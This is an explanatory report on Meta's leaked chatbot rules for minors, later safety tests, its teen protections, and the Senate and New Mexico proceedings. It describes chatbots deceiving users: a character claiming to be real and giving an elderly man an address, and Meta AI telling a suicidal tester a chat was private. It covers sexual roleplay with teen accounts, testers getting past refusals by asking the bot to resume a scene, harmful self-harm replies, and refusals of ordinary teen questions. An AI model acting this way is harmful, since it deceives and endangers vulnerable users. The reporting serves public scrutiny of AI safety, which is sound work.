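# Meta's AI chatbot policies for minors and the political fallout

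## Meta's chatbots and the internal rules Reuters revealed

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers generative AI chatbots that produce text or images in response to what a person types. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz revealed in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) that Meta's internal rules had allowed these chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and a New Mexico court later considered what Meta's chatbots may do with minors. Over the same period, Meta put tens of millions of dollars into political committees concerned with state regulation of AI.

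### Meta AI and AI characters

Meta AI, one of two products the rules covered, is a general-purpose assistant comparable to ChatGPT or Google Gemini. People can use it inside Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram or on its own, according to *Meta AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. They can talk to it privately or bring it into a group chat by typing its name.

AI characters are chatbots with a name and a personality, which people message much as they would a friend. Meta launched 28 of its own in the fall of 2023, many tied to athletes, rappers and influencers, and deleted them less than a year later. But users made most of the characters on its apps, according to *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). In July 2024, Meta launched AI Studio, its tool for making characters, in the United States. It invited anyone to start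 from a template or a blank page and choose a name, personality, tone and picture (Meta, 2024). The maker could keep the character private, share it with friends, or let strangers find it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Since August 10, 2026, nobody has been able to create or edit characters, though existing ones remain active.

The minimum age for Meta AI is 13, the same as for Meta's social apps. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, notes that the chatbot lacks strong age verification and that people can use it without logging in. Teenagers with an Instagram or Messenger account can find the chatbots easily, since the assistant is built into the app and AI characters reply in the same inbox as classmates and relatives. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that this placement makes the chatbots seem more human,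 because users have learned to treat direct messages as personal.

Meta had restricted one route to the characters before the rules became public. In late April 2025, days after the Wall Street Journal reported that some characters had talked about sex with accounts registered to children, reporters tried to open AI Studio, where people make and discover characters, from accounts with birthdates under 18. They got an error message, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. Adult accounts still worked. Teenagers must still have had some access to the characters, because Meta didn't cut it off entirely until January 2026. Even then, they could still use the Meta AI assistant, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

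### The Content Risk Standards

The document that Horwitz obtained is titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and is more than 200 pages long. According to his story, which Global News also ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, it defined which replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. Parents could have learned that standards of this kind existed from ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, which Meta hosts on its site. The guide mentioned "content standards" for what the model may produce but did not set them out.

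Bellan (2025), in *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, reports that the document paired sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable replies and explained the reasoning that separated them. The format works roughly like a marking guide, in which someone judging a chatbot's answer compares it with the nearest example. The published excerpts do not make clear how much the examples counted in training. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about this in a letter of September 8, 2025, and also asked how examples got into the document and who approved them (Markey, 2025).

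Replies labeled "acceptable" were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to the document. Under these rules, a contractor who saw a chatbot flirt with a child had no reason to correct it, though the label does not establish that Meta wanted such replies. In practice, allowing them may differ little from wanting them, since a chatbot is unlikely to stop giving a kind of reply that nobody marks as wrong.

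The central provision on children made it acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but it could not describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay. In one example, a user addressed the chatbot as a lover and mentioned still being in high school. In the acceptable reply, the chatbot described physical closeness and declared its love. The unacceptable reply, which appears in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*, referred openly to imminent sex. The chatbot acted as a child's romantic partner in both replies, and the rule distinguished them only by how explicit the language was.

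A separate provision covered remarks about a child's looks. Chatbots could describe a child as attractive, and one approved example had a chatbot admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. They could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. That cutoff is odd because Meta's minimum age is 13, so the explicit ban protected only children who were not supposed to be on the service. The published wording leaves out users aged 13 to 17, though Horwitz published only excerpts, and another passage may have covered them. Markey pointed out that Meta says it keeps young children off its platforms, yet its staff wrote hypothetical chats with them.

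The rules on other subjects also banned an extreme version of something and allowed the version just short of it. Chatbots could not use hate speech, but an exception let them demean people for characteristics such as race, as long as the language did not dehumanize them. They could, for example, help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could not give definitive medical recommendations, but they could tell a user that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate.

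Horwitz's other story that day was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairments after a stroke. He died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character Meta had created. Its messages had assured him that she was real and had given him an address. Horwitz found no restrictions in the Content Risk Standards on chatbots telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them.

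### Meta's explanation

Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, did not dispute the text. He told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. Meta told Engadget that it has clear policies prohibiting content that sexualizes children and, separately, hundreds of examples and notes in which teams were "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". Stone told Bellan, of TechCrunch, that the erroneous notes "were added to the underlying document". He did not say who had added them or how long they had been there, according to Peters's story for The Verge, *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*.

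Stone's explanation fits badly with the approvals. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules, as did its chief ethicist. They may have read the passages on children and let them through, or they may have approved a very long document without reading every example, which would be careless but plausible. Or someone may have added the passages after the approval. Only this last possibility would make the passages a plain error of the kind Stone described. It is also the easiest to demonstrate, because a company can look up when a line was added to a file and by whom. Stone gave no such date or name.

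The passages also look like deliberate decisions about what to allow. They pair a permission with a matching prohibition and give sample replies for both, following the same pattern as the rules on race and medicine, which Meta did not call mistakes.

In Meta's favour, approval of a 200-page document is weak evidence that a particular executive endorsed a particular sentence in it. Meta may also have had a general policy against sexualizing children that these examples contradicted, since large companies often contradict themselves in writing. But a contractor deciding whether a reply passes would follow the worked example, whatever a more general text prohibits. Belanger (2025), in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, raises a related difficulty. Meta says its policies prohibit "sexualized role play between adults and minors", but outsiders can't tell what it counts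 as sexualized. If the word covers only descriptions of sexual acts, the high school example was consistent with the policy all along.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two of them said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this, though it had earlier denied to the Wall Street Journal that Zuckerberg "resisted adding safeguards". The employees are anonymous, and nothing they said shows that Zuckerberg saw the passages on children. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, DZRH's report on New Mexico's allegations, cites internal emails from the state's case in which safety staff objected in January 2024 to romantic chatbots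 that portrayed minors for adult users. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking".

The public evidence suggests that the passages were more likely a decision by Meta's staff that the company later regretted than an accident. That conclusion could change if Meta published the document's history.

### What Meta removed and what it kept

Meta removed the rule allowing romantic or sensual conversations with children, along with the roleplay examples, after Reuters sent questions in early August 2025. It made the change shortly before the story was published. Markey wrote that Meta revised the rules only after the story made them public, but his underlying complaint, that Meta acted only once outsiders had found the text, still holds. Stone told Bellan that Meta no longer allowed its chatbots to have flirtatious or romantic conversations with children, and that users aged 13 and over could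 still use the chatbots.

Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults, and Stone said it had not revised the other passages Reuters flagged. The company had no comment on the example about race.

Meta also declined to hand over the revised document, so nobody outside the company could check the change. Sarah Gardner, who runs the child safety group Heat Initiative, told Bellan that Meta must release the new guidelines if it had really corrected the problem. Her request was reasonable, because deleting a line that calls something acceptable does not prohibit it, and a contractor who finds no example on the point has to guess. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, found it understandable that Meta kept the document confidential, but also frustrating, because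 rulebooks like this are some of the best documentation of how chatbots can be expected to behave.

### Hosting speech and producing it

Since 1996, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has largely shielded platforms from liability for what users post, on the theory that the user is the speaker and the platform only carries the speech. Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of the permitted material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She distinguished between a platform hosting a user's troubling post and a company producing such material itself through a chatbot. The law has no settled answer yet, she said, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

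Her distinction is harder to apply to AI characters, because a user may have written the personality. But the user writes only the description, and Meta's model composes each message a teenager receives. Meta's staff and contractors trained that model under Meta's rules, so a character's reply is hard to see as simply the user's speech. Meta's complaint system still treated the two alike. When Belanger asked how a child could report a disturbing reply, Stone said that people can report a chatbot's message the same way they report one from another person.

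### The limits of a leaked rulebook

The Content Risk Standards, which Meta confirmed were authentic, are good evidence of what the company permitted but poor evidence of what its chatbots actually did. A chatbot may rarely produce replies that its makers would tolerate, and it may produce others that they have forbidden. Stone acknowledged that Meta had inconsistently enforced its ban on sexualized conversations with minors. Measuring how often such conversations took place would require records of real chats, or at least systematic tests with accounts registered to teenagers.

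Harm is even harder to infer from a set of rules. Wongbandue's death followed a chatbot's messages, but he was an adult, so it is not evidence about children. Meta may not have had figures on harm to children either. Belanger found that the Meta AI interface let users mark a "bad response" but not report a chat. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer and child-safety whistleblower, told her that the company knows most teenagers won't use a feature labelled "Report". Bejar wants Meta to count the children who have a bad experience with a chatbot, whether or not they file a complaint.

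## Tests of the chatbots and the protections Meta added for teenagers

Reporters and child-safety researchers tested Meta's chatbots from accounts registered to teenagers before and after Reuters published the rules. These tests can show that a chatbot will give a certain kind of reply, but they are much weaker evidence of how often real teenagers receive one, because the testers choose what to type.

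### Sexual roleplay with accounts registered to minors

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025) drew on hundreds of test conversations over several months, in which reporters posed as users of different ages, sometimes through Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. When the testing began in January, Meta AI engaged in sexual roleplay with those accounts, even if the tester first gave an age and school grade. Many user-made characters also had sexual conversations with supposed minors. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

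Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the AI responses that users under 18 received over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

That is one in 5,000 responses, which doesn't show how many teenagers received one. If Meta's chatbots sent minors 100 million responses in a month (a hypothetical figure, since the total isn't public), 20,000 of them would be sexual. Meta also did the counting itself. Its figure could still be right without contradicting the Journal, whose reporters wanted to know whether the chatbots would send minors sexual responses at all.

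Meta's spokesman also suggested that only people who "spend hours manipulating our products" would get such results. This part of the objection is less convincing, because The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal note by a Meta employee, who wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even with a user who had said they were 13.

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta created a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing. The leaked rules had roughly the same policy of allowing romance but blocking sex. In the days before publication, testers found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic roleplay with users who said they were underage. Apparently, stating an age in the chat did not reliably trigger the protections for accounts registered with a teenager's birth date.

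### Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders

Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, released its assessment of Meta AI on August 28, two weeks after the Reuters story. Its testers, working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, posed as teenagers on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. The transcripts it later gave the Senate came from accounts registered to 14-year-olds.

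*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) reports that only about one in five conversations with clear suicide or self-harm content led to an appropriate crisis response. Torney, who runs the group's AI programs, was testifying to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. He did not say how many conversations there were, so the sample may have been too small to give a reliable estimate.

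In some tests, Meta AI took part in planning a joint suicide or helped a tester plan an extreme diet. It recommended weight-loss influencers to a tester who had described a month of severe dieting. Its memory feature, which stores details about a user to personalize later chats, saved one tester's falling weight and brought it up again, but did not save that she loved her sister and liked history class. AI characters claimed to have seen testers in the school hallway. Yet Common Sense Media found that the chatbots sometimes refused ordinary questions about friendships and growing up.

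The assessment was more favorable on sexual content. Meta AI had become "much better" at filtering it for teen accounts, though it did not always block explicit roleplay and it missed a tester's description of grooming by a teacher. Torney told the senators that the problem "has not been fixed". The assessment's wording, that it had not been "entirely fixed", is more accurate and suggests that Meta's spring changes had some effect.

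Common Sense Media was also campaigning to keep under-18s off Meta's AI companions, and its testers were looking for failures. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI on Instagram Reportedly Facilitated Suicide and Eating Disorder Roleplay* notes that the evidence comes from structured testing, not confirmed harm to an identified user. But Torney said The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results. Meta's complaint about manufactured scenarios would also be weaker here, because a teenager in crisis might well tell a chatbot so plainly.

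Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again, alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025). The chatbots had improved on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions. Common Sense Media called all four unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. The improvement was reported for the group, so it is only modest evidence that Meta AI itself had improved.

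### Meta's changes since August 2025

In late August 2025, Meta announced its first new protections since the Reuters story. As an interim measure, it began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also said teenagers would have access only to characters that promote education and creativity, not to user-made ones such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*. The Journal had reported that in late 2024 Zuckerberg approved barring registered teen accounts from user-made characters, but teenagers evidently still had some access.

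Torney said that his colleagues could still get harmful replies on September 12, including an approving one to a tester who hinted at misusing laxatives. This shows that teenagers did not have the full protection on the day Meta announced it, but not that the finished version failed, since Meta had described the retraining as in progress.

In October, Mosseri and Wang (2025), the heads of Instagram and of Meta's AI work, set out a plan for parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see the topics their teenagers discussed with characters and with Meta AI. The controls were due to arrive first on Instagram, early in 2026.

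That week Meta had also said that its chatbots' replies to teenagers would follow a standard inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta later added a note that the association had neither worked on the settings nor endorsed them. The "13+" label therefore reflects Meta's own judgment of what suits a 13-year-old.

Meta had not yet released the controls for characters when it said on January 23, 2026, that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide "in the coming weeks". The suspension covers people who have given a teenager's birth date and those who claim to be adults but who Meta's age-prediction technology indicates are probably teenagers. Meta said the suspension would last until a new version of the characters was ready with the promised controls, but gave no date for their return.

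Meta says teenagers cannot currently use AI characters. Its help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* states that teenagers can chat only with Meta AI and that Meta has removed the ways into AI Studio for users under 18.

Since then Meta has concentrated on telling parents more about how teenagers use the assistant. In April 2026 it began showing supervising parents in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil the topics of their teenagers' chats with it (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). Parents see these topics through Meta's parental supervision tools, which link a parent's account to a teenager's.

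In July, Meta began alerting parents if a chat with Meta AI suggests that their child may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts go to parents who use Instagram supervision in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026), and Meta promised to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. It also said that it was using feedback from more than 75 clinicians to keep Meta AI from ending such conversations too abruptly, a problem that a simple ban on the subject can cause.

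On October 5, 2026, Meta added parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The launch was worldwide, but all countries did not yet have the same protections. In Japan, parents got the topic list before Meta had introduced its 13+ standard for the chatbot's replies (CoRRiENTE, 2026, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*). Later that month, Meta extended its alerts about repeated self-harm searches from Instagram to Facebook and said it would also notify parents about conversations with Meta AI (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

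### A 15-year-old with a supervised account

Suppose a 15-year-old in the United States gives Instagram a true birth date and has a parent linked through supervision. Meta puts the teenager in a Teen Account, its restricted account for users aged 13 to 17, with the 13+ setting. The teenager can use Meta AI but not AI characters. If the chat turns romantic, Meta AI should decline.

Family Center, Meta's page for supervising parents, lists up to ten topics that a teenager asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. If the teenager asks about photosynthesis, an after-school snack and a friend who isn't getting along with his siblings, the parent sees "Academics", "Lifestyle" and "Relationships". The list includes topics on which Meta AI refused to answer, but it doesn't show the teenager's messages or the replies. The teenager can see the same list.

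The topics are very broad. When a parent taps one, Meta shows all its subtopics, whether or not the teenager raised them. A question about stretching before a run would appear under "Health and Well-being", next to emotional health and substance use. "Relationships" covers friendships and family as well as "interactions with AI". If Meta AI had a romantic conversation with a teenager, the parent might see "Relationships", the same topic shown for a chat about a friend's trouble with a sibling. The list can give a parent a reason to ask questions, but it is a poor way to detect the kind of chat that the leaked rules allowed.

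Parents can limit time on the app, schedule breaks and switch the teenager to Limited Content, a stricter setting in which Meta AI refuses more kinds of requests. Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, reported that the controls announced in October 2025 would not let parents turn off the Meta AI assistant, and Meta's later announcements don't add a way to do so. Parents can also block individual characters, but this has no effect while teenagers can't access any of them.

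If a teenager writes something that suggests self-harm, Meta's detection system flags the chat and a person reviews it before the parent gets an alert. When the meaning is unclear, Meta says it will send the alert anyway and accept some false alarms. It has not said how long the review takes, which could matter in an emergency. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when anyone, adult or teenager, appears to be at imminent risk of suicide. The July alerts do not cover eating disorders, where Common Sense Media's testers had found serious failures, so a parent would see only the topic "Health and Well-being".

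A teenager without a linked parent keeps the Teen Account defaults: the 13+ setting, no AI characters, and referrals to a crisis line when needed. No parent sees the topics of the teenager's chats or receives alerts.

A teenager who gives an adult birth date can avoid nearly all of these protections. Unless Meta's age-prediction technology detects the account, the teenager gets the adult service, including AI characters and the romantic roleplay that Meta still allows for adults. Meta has not said how many such accounts the technology misses. In an August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general, which also limits teenagers' time on its apps, Meta (2026) promised to strengthen the technology. Changes to how it verifies ages could take up to a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta also wants app stores to verify ages and share the information with apps, which would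 help with false birth dates but would shift much of the job to Apple and Google.

### Defaults, supervision and privacy

Default protections apply to every teenager whose age Meta has right, but supervision protects only those whose parents have set it up. Meta said in April 2026 that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year. It did not give the number, and a doubling from a very low level would still leave most teenagers unsupervised. In 2025 it had not disclosed what percentage of parents used its controls either, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Many parents also don't know that their teenagers use AI chatbots. In research Torney cited, seven in ten teenagers reported using them, but only 37% of their parents knew.

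Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* reports that Fairplay, a US children's advocacy group, objects that the topic lists make parents responsible for safety instead of the platform. The objection is strongest for romantic chats, where Meta can change the product for everyone. The January suspension probably did more for teenagers than the character controls planned in October would have, because it did not depend on a parent finding a setting. Involving parents is easier to justify for suicide and self-harm, since even a chatbot that responds well can't sit with a child or take them to a doctor.

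Letting parents see chat topics and receive alerts takes away some of a teenager's privacy. Larry Magid, who runs ConnectSafely, said in Meta's announcement that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. Showing parents topics rather than transcripts is a reasonable compromise for ordinary chats, though the broad labels could lead a parent to suspect something the teenager never asked about. The alerts intrude further, because a reviewer at Meta reads the flagged chat. Some teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot as a result. That would be harmful for those who have nobody safe to tell, though it would be good if others turned to a person instead.

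Teenagers should at least know about the arrangement before they type. In one of Common Sense Media's 2025 transcripts, a tester threatened suicide and then asked whether the conversation was private. Meta AI said it was. A supervised teenager who got that answer today would be badly misled.

### Protections that outsiders have tested

Outsiders have tested how Meta AI handles sexual content and talk about self-harm, with mixed results on both. Those tests date from 2025, so they do not cover the suspension of AI characters or the supervision tools Meta launched in 2026. The public has only Meta's own statements about the topic lists, the alerts, the Limited Content setting and the accuracy of age prediction. Clinicians reviewed replies to hundreds of prompts at Meta's request, but the company's announcement did not include their scores.

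Most of these protections would be easy to check. A researcher with a test account registered to a 15-year-old could look for AI characters in an afternoon. They could also use a linked parent account to compare the topic list with the actual chat. Testing the alerts is harder, because it means sending false signs of distress to Meta's reviewers.

The tools may not work as described. Fairplay called the July alerts "a step in the right direction" but urged skepticism, citing *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a report that found two-thirds of Meta's safety tools for Instagram Teen Accounts ineffective or missing. Meta rejected the report, which covered Instagram's older protections and so is limited evidence of whether a chatbot alert will reach a parent. The states' settlement provides for an independent auditor to check Meta's compliance every year for five years. But the terms Meta has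 listed concern feeds, notifications, time limits and age checks and do not mention chatbots, so the audits may never test Meta AI's replies.

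## Hawley's investigation and the court rulings

In August 2025, a Senate subcommittee demanded the records that could show how the passages on children got into Meta's chatbot rules. Only Meta has those records. New Mexico sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram before most of the company's AI characters existed. That case ended in a court order on chatbots, although they were a small part of it.

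### Hawley's demand for records

On August 15, 2025, the day after the Reuters story, Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. He said the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's generative AI products enabled "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children" and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

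Hawley gave Meta until September 19 to produce every draft, redline and final version of the Content Risk Standards. A redline marks what an editor added or deleted, so these files could show whether the passages on children were in the document when Meta approved it. He also asked who had decided to remove those passages, when and why.

Hawley also asked for safety reviews and incident logs that mentioned minors, romantic roleplay or in-person meetups, and for documents on what Meta does when it doesn't know a user's age. He wanted drafts of what Meta had told Congress, the Federal Trade Commission, advertisers and app stores about protecting minors. Those drafts matter most for determining whether Meta deceived anyone, because an investigator would have to compare Meta's assurances with what its staff knew when they wrote them.

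The letter is weak evidence about Meta's conduct because Hawley had no documents of his own and relied on news reports and Meta's acknowledgment that they were accurate. He didn't mention a subpoena, which a committee can use to force a company to comply if it refuses a request.

Zuckerberg turned down an invitation to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. The subcommittee held its hearing without him in mid-September. Three parents described harm to their children, and Torney presented Common Sense Media's tests of Meta AI. Hawley did not say in his summary which companies' chatbots the children had used, so we can learn little from it about Meta's chatbots in particular.

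On September 18, a day before Meta's first deadline, Hawley widened the investigation by sending document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap as well as Meta, with answers due by October 17. The wider scope made sense if the problem was common to the industry, but it drew attention away from who at Meta had approved the rules, which investigators could not learn from the other companies' files.

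Hawley offered to discuss confidentiality agreements for proprietary material, so Meta could have complied in full without any of the documents becoming public. Neither of his letters promised a public report.

### Letters from other officials

Senator Markey's September 8 letter raised some of the same issues. In late August, 44 state attorneys general had already sent a joint letter to 13 AI and technology companies and singled out Meta, according to Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures*.

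The attorneys general wrote that social media had harmed children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough", a passage quoted in *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Their letter adds little to Hawley's as evidence of what Meta's chatbots did, because it was also based on press reports. But it carried a more immediate threat, since an attorney general can sue a company under state consumer protection law without waiting for Congress.

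### What the New Mexico jury decided

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on December 5, 2023, about 20 months before the rules leaked. The court split the case in two. A jury would decide whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, and a judge would then decide whether its platforms were a public nuisance, meaning they harmed the community's health or safety.

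The jury trial ran from February 2 to March 24, 2026, and concerned what Meta had told or failed to tell young people about the risks of its platforms. The jurors deliberated for one day and found Meta liable, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes how jurors calculated the penalty. The judge told them to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would not have used one if it had. They arrived at 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million.

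A "violation" in this case was therefore roughly one misinformed young user, not an incident of abuse or a conversation with a chatbot. Meta's data showed 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. The jury's figure is about 38% of that number, although the two counts may cover different periods and people.

Unless a higher court overturns it, the verdict establishes that Meta misled young New Mexicans about its platforms, but nothing specific about chatbots. The only chatbot testimony the judge later cited came in May, after the jury trial had ended.

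### The nuisance ruling

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May and ruled for the state on August 6. He took his main analogy from Meta, whose lawyers had argued that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but may not shut it down. Biedscheid agreed and wrote that the platforms were the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children were the pollution.

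The analogy also limited what he was willing to order. He thought infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms contributed to compulsive use, but he did not order changes to them. Such changes would affect how Meta presents other people's content, which raised First Amendment and Section 230 problems, and would put Meta at a disadvantage to competitors who were not in court. Instead he capped under-18s at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, restricted notifications at night and during school hours, and required regular safety information on both apps.

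Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million. The money goes into a fund for repairing the harm, though Education Week (2026) described it as a fine. Treatment gets $420 million and screening $90 million, with the rest going to prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program. Biedscheid cut it to five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies shared responsibility. If both this order and the jury's penalty survive, Meta will owe New Mexico about $942 million in total.

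Much of the evidence for the nuisance was statistical. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively show that social media causes such concerns. The judge found their approach too restrictive and accepted Ward's analysis.

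Whoever is right, the estimate can't be applied to chatbots. Ward relied on a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, and Meta didn't introduce its first AI characters until that fall, so the survey could capture almost none of their effect.

### Four paragraphs on chatbots

Four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs deal with chatbots. In one, Biedscheid found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extended to sexualized use of its chatbots. He cited testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots in this way and why it was dangerous for users under 18. The finding does not include an estimate of how many children in New Mexico had such conversations, and the judgment does not mention the leaked rules.

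Biedscheid also noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks and safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as instructed. He thought the company should have expected mischievous or malicious use.

This is a good reply to Meta's objection that the Wall Street Journal's test scenarios were manufactured. A company that knows teenagers will push against its controls can't treat a persistent tester as wholly unlike a real user. But the judge's point is about foreseeability and doesn't establish how common sexual conversations with teenagers were.

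The order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 "from engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions with Meta's artificial intelligence chatbots". Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot "in a manner that simulates or discusses a sexualized or romantic interaction" with anyone under 18.

For teenagers, this resembles what Meta says it already does, but Meta can no longer relax the policy on its own in New Mexico while the order is in force. The word "prevent" also sets a strict standard, because Meta can train a chatbot to refuse romance but can't guarantee that it always will. Biedscheid set no acceptable rate of failure, so on a literal reading, Meta's earlier figure of 0.02% sexual responses for users under 18 would still include some breaches.

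The restriction on adults addresses a different problem, a chatbot that plays a child. But the word "discusses" could also cover an adult who describes being abused at 15 and asks Meta AI for help, since that person is arguably discussing a sexualized interaction with a minor. The judge presumably did not want Meta to refuse such a request, but a cautious company might.

### The internal emails

In January 2026, the emails in which Meta's safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots portraying minors became public in New Mexico's case. They are better evidence than Hawley's letter, because Meta's own staff wrote them at the time, and they show that some of them knew of the risk by January 2024. They are less conclusive about the state's allegation that Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sexual chatbots for minors, because an employee's account of what he wanted is secondhand and the state chose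 which messages to highlight. Stone's complaint of cherry-picking would be more convincing if Meta released the surrounding messages. Biedscheid did not cite the emails in his judgment, so his ruling doesn't settle what Zuckerberg decided.

### Gaps in the chatbot order

The order plainly protects a 15-year-old in Albuquerque who tries to start a romance with Meta AI on Instagram, but it may not protect one who does so on WhatsApp. Biedscheid found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance, since it doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers, and he wrote that his orders "do not apply to WhatsApp".

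That reasoning fits the risk of adults finding children through recommendations, but it fits chatbots poorly because a teenager can open Meta AI on WhatsApp without Meta recommending anyone. The chatbot paragraph refers to Meta's chatbots in general, so the state could argue that it covers them wherever they appear. Meta could cite the more explicit sentence in response. It is also unclear whether the separate Meta AI app is covered, as the judge did not list it among the platforms relevant to the case.

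Enforcement will depend heavily on New Mexico. The state asked for a child safety monitor, but Biedscheid refused, calling the proposed standards vague. Meta must instead file a compliance report with the court every June and December, and the state can seek further orders or penalties if it finds a breach. Since Meta writes the reports, the state would be wise to test the chatbots itself.

The restrictions last five years. They apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them, as Education Week noted. Meta said in August that it would appeal. If it posts a bond to secure what it owes, the five-year period pauses during the appeal.

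The judge explained at length why Section 230 did not bar a claim about the design of Facebook and Instagram, and why the First Amendment kept him from altering their feeds, but he did not analyze how either law applies to chatbots. Section 230 would probably protect Meta less when its own model writes the replies. A free-speech argument is harder to dismiss, particularly against a rule on what adults may discuss.

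### The settlement with the other states

Nearly all the other states settled with Meta on August 26, 2026. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict young people and of misrepresenting the risks. A federal judge in Oakland, California, approved the consent judgment that day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). A consent judgment is a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order.

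The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) valued the agreement at up to $17.1 billion. Meta will pay over ten years. The Colorado Attorney General's Office explains in *Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta* that the agreement also resolves separate claims about Facebook users' data and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy.

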